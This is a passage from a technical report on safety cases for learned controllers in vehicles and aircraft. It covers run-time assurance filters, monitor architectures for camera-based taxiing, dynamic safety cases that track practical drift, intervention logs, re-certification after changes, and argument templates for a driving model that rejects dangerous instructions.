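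Rowanhill and colleagues leave out the arguments about failures and faults because they consider the handbook's standard methods applicable there. This is a significant gap for a reader who wants to judge the filter, since even a correct filter gives no protection if its computer stops. The researchers also ran out of time to analyse sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour, so their finding that only two criteria need an argument applies to only two sections of the handbook.

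A companion study, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test called Have Leash. A network trained by reinforcement learning would fly an unmanned wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft, while a barrier-function filter prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside its area. The study used a method from Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, to look for four kinds of unsafe command: those given in the wrong situation, those needed but not given, those given too early or too late, and those applied for too long or too short a time. The braking car's filter can likewise brake for no reason, fail to brake, brake too late or release the brakes before the car has stopped.

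The filter would have been one of several protections in Have Leash. The test aircraft restricts experiments to a small part of what it can safely do and automatically switches off the experimental controller at the limits. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time. An earlier, even more cautious test programme in 2015 had its automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions only record when it would have intervened, while the safety pilot flew the avoidance manoeuvres.

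### Taxiing with a learned camera system

In autonomous taxiing, the learned component is a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line. A conventional controller steers by that estimate. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes a version with a wing-mounted camera and a network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

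Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute worked together on such systems in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires confidence that the software does nothing unintended. Engineers usually get this by tracing the code to requirements and checking that tests exercise all of it. They cannot do this for a trained network because nothing in it corresponds to a requirement. The Collins architecture is instead meant to guarantee that any unintended behaviour in the network does not affect safety.

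Four monitors run alongside the network.

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity to estimate the distance from the centre line | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When the other two estimates are unavailable |
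| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To decide when normal taxiing can resume after an intervention |

A selector picks the most trustworthy estimate. A contingency manager then orders normal taxiing, slow taxiing or a halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. The slow mode avoids many unnecessary stops. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots, pointing 5° away from the centre line and braking at 2 m/s², needs 41 m to stop and drifts 3.6 m sideways. At half the speed, it stops in about 10 m and drifts 0.9 m, so the manager can wait longer for the network to recover.

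Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software satisfies them. The AGREE tool checked the contracts between components, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The Resolute tool built the safety case from the architecture model, with separate branches for the variety of monitors, the correctness of the generated software and the avoidance of unnecessary stops.

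The engineers deliberately tested the system with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and taxied the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and taxied it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but as with the wheeled loader, there were too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

The proofs cover the logic that chooses between the monitors. If the chosen estimate is wrong, the logic will work as proved but issue the wrong command. The four monitors are also not fully independent. The computer-vision monitor resets the position of the GPS monitor, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the vision software mistakes a tar seam for the centre line, its error can spread to both. The inertial monitor is useful only briefly, since a constant acceleration error of 0.01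 m/s² becomes a position error of 18 m after a minute.

Cofer himself raises the main objection, that engineers may not be able to build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because conventional instruments can measure the distance from a painted line. A car that has to recognise any possible obstacle has no such simple substitute. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses both tasks as benchmarks, but it describes camera-based emergency braking as still an open problem and applies its verification procedure only to that task.

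Another approach derives the monitor from the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a finite model of the taxiing controller and the aircraft's motion, without the network, to compute every sequence of position estimates for which the aircraft stays on the taxiway. At run time, a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the network's estimates depart from these sequences. The guarantee applies to any network, but only as far as the finite model matches the aircraft. A monitor that receives only the network's estimates, and not the true position, has to forbid more sequences.

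Engineers can also look for the network's weaknesses before it goes into service. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a program to search a flight simulator for conditions in which Boeing's experimental taxiing system failed, then retrained the network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) reports later work on collision avoidance, in which a verification tool showed that a network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. He also describes an architecture in which a monitor predicts the outcome of the network's plan and switches to a conventional planner if necessary. He concludes that complex networks, such as those for vision, cannot yet meet the objectives for the most critical functions, but that simple networks with a few numerical inputs might.

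### Keeping the case current

A safety case describes the system its developers expect to run. After approval, operators may loosen a safeguard slightly to save time, see no accident and loosen another. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call the resulting gap between approved and actual risk "practical drift". They propose a dynamic safety case, in which measurements from operation update the risk estimates behind the argument.

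The example is an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. Obscured markings or a controller fault can take the aircraft too far from the centre line, and it may then run off the side of the runway. Four barriers should prevent the deviation: run-time monitoring, a standby controller, redundancy, and a perception failover that disengages the neural network. Emergency braking is a fifth barrier, used if the aircraft deviates anyway. Each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed.

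A safety indicator combines a measured quantity with a threshold and a period. For the perception failover, the indicator is at most two failures in ten taxi runs. Denney and Pai derive it from 32 hypothetical flight tests in which the failover worked 24 times (75%). The threshold is too tight to be a useful alarm on its own, because a failover that still worked 75% of the time would exceed it in almost half of all sets of ten runs.

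Suppose operators now let the network stay engaged for longer, to get aircraft off the runway faster, and record four failures in ten runs. The updated integrity combines the tests and the runs:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%.

In the example, the estimated probability of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, the two changes raise the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway from 1.6·10⁻⁵ to 2.4·10⁻⁵. Both values fall in the "low" category of the standard risk matrix, so a review by category would not detect the increase. The risk ratio, the new probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49. If the operators also relax emergency braking, the probability rises to 2.4·10⁻⁴, about 15 times the original, and exceeds the approved limit even if no aircraft has left the runway.

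Denney and Pai maintain that a late disengagement still counts as a failure after operators have relaxed the rule. If the definition of failure changed with practice, the data would not show the drift in practice.

The figures are only illustrative, but the calculation has two weaknesses that would matter with real data. The 32 tests cover the failover as designed, which the operators have since changed. It worked in only 60% of the ten runs after the change, and averaging in the old tests hides part of the decline. The example is also inconsistent about how often the failover was needed. It counts all six runs without a failure as successes, yet assumes obscured markings in only four of the ten runs. If the failover was needed only in those four, it failed every time, and the combined estimate is 24 out of 36, or 67%. The F-16 programme had the same problem of missing denominators.

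Denney and Pai built a prototype in NASA's AdvoCATE tool, which imports measurements and shows each indicator in green or red next to the claim it supports. So far it updates only the average values, not the uncertainty around them.

### What an intervention log can reveal

A log of the filter's interventions is the obvious source of such measurements. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting delays, false alarms, margins, task success and successful recoveries in evaluations. The braking car's log could record all of these, along with the proposed command, the actual command and the software version. The most useful entries are those that engineers can use to spot a problem before an assumption fails.

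| Trend in the log | Possible cause | Part of the safety case to review |
|---|---|---|
| More interventions per hour | Worse controller, harder routes | Rate of critical events |
| Weakest braking falls from 4.6 to 4.2 m/s² | Worn pads, poorer road surface | Lower limit of 4 m/s² on braking |
| Longer time from command to braking | Overloaded computer, ageing brakes | Limit of 0.1 s on the delay |
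| More stops with nothing on the recorded images | False detections | Rate of needless stops |

Some of these trends become clear quickly. In the earlier example, a critical event occurs once in 1,000 hours, so a hundred private cars that each run for 400 hours a year should have about 40 critical events a year. A count of 60 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Rare misses need a different treatment. Suppose the filter missed 3 of 30,000 staged events before approval, and then misses 1 of the 40 events in its first year. If it really missed one event in 10,000, the chance of any miss among 40 would be only 0.4%. Engineers should therefore investigate that one miss as a sign that the staged tests were unrepresentative, even though combining the figures as in the taxiing example gives 4 misses in 30,040 events, a seemingly harmless risk ratio of 1.33.

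The most dangerous failures do not appear in the filter's log. If the camera shared by the controller and the filter misses an obstacle, the filter treats the road as clear and logs nothing. Fewer logged interventions can therefore mean either that the controller has improved or that the filter is detecting less. To tell which, engineers need data from a source the filter does not depend on, such as collision reports or a second sensor that is not used for control.

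### What must be redone after a change

Wan and colleagues proved that developers can replace the controller without a new safety argument if they leave the state estimate, the calculation of permitted commands and the backup controller unchanged, and if no command can bypass the filter. A bypass can be hard to recognise. For example, if the filter skips its check whenever the network's reported confidence is high, an overconfident network can send any command unchecked. A filter may safely use the network's suggestions to narrow the set of permitted commands, but not to widen it.

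This rule applies to guarantees that hold for the worst possible controller. Many safety cases also contain averages, such as one critical event per 1,000 hours, which describe one version of the controller on particular roads. The table lists the evidence about the braking car that each kind of change affects.

| Change | Evidence that usually remains valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controller | Invariance proof, brake tests, filter code | Rate of critical events, share of faults common to controller and filter, needless stops, perception errors on the new controller's routes |
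| New filter threshold or release condition | Brake tests, sensor error bounds | Proof and its fit to the car, code verification, timing, staged tests, effects on following traffic |
| New camera or perception network | Invariance proof if the error bounds stay the same, brake tests | Detection and distance errors, delay, faults shared with other sensors |
| Wider operational design domain | Parts of the code verification | Hazard analysis, disturbance bounds, sensor tests, detection of the new limits, and often the safe set |

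Widening the domain usually requires the most rework because it affects most of the assumptions at once. If the braking car may drive at 12 m/s instead of 6, its filter has to start braking 21.3 m from an obstacle instead of 6.4 m. The formula and its proof stay the same, but every test that showed the sensors reporting obstacles by 6.5 m is no longer enough.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes managing such changes with contracts that are versioned like software. A contract for a perception network would state the conditions under which its outputs are reliable, how uncertain they are and how quickly they arrive. Engineers would update it whenever the network, its training data, the domain or the evidence from operation changes. When the contract's conditions don't hold, the network should report "unknown"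 rather than guess. The contracts would show which claims a change affects, but Zheng and colleagues present the approach as a research agenda, not a tested method.

### A driving model that has to refuse bad instructions

Some newer driving systems have no separate filter for a safety argument to cover. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and plain-language instructions and outputs driving actions with an explanation. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while a pedestrian is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two argument templates for this problem and applies them to SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

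One template supports the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by situation, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing. Yu and colleagues found these situations by extending the usual automotive hazard analysis to list the expected results of safe instructions as well as the harm from dangerous ones. The second template matters because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless. Filters need a similar claim that they don't interfere with safe actions.

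The protection here is the learned model itself. Each claim that SimLingo refuses an instruction depends on how it behaved in a sample of situations, and an instruction that is safe on one street can be deadly on another. The argument has no safe set, invariance proof or backup controller, so retraining the model puts all the evidence in doubt. With a filter behind the model, engineers could argue that the car will not hit an obstacle, whatever instruction the model accepts. They would still need the templates for dangers outside the failure set, such as an instruction to speed up at a yellow light. The templates are also at an early stage, since Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work and the argument covers driving in a simulator.

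### Has an authority accepted such a case?

As of December 2026, there is no known public safety case for a filtered learned controller that an authority has accepted. The closest example is a certificate for a driverless tractor that tows goods around ports and logistics yards. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD assessed the machine's perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity under the EU's new Machinery Regulation. TÜV SÜD says this is the first machine it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the tractor is the first model with a new platform from the British company Oxa. The certificate shows that an independent assessor can accept AI in a safety function, but it gives outsiders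 no safety argument to examine.

Regulators sometimes make their objections public. In June 2026 the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject Tesla's FSD (Supervised) unless the company removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits, according to Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*. A filter that only prevents collisions would not have resolved this objection, because its failure set would not include speeding.

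Some developers publish a score instead of an argument. PlusAI, which plans to launch driverless trucks in 2027, reported a "Safety Case Readiness" of 93.4% for the first half of 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Such a score may help a company track its work, but outsiders cannot tell from it what is missing. If the braking car's engineers had supported 21 of their 22 lowest-level claims, they could report 95%, and the unsupported claim might be that the sensors report every obstacle in time.
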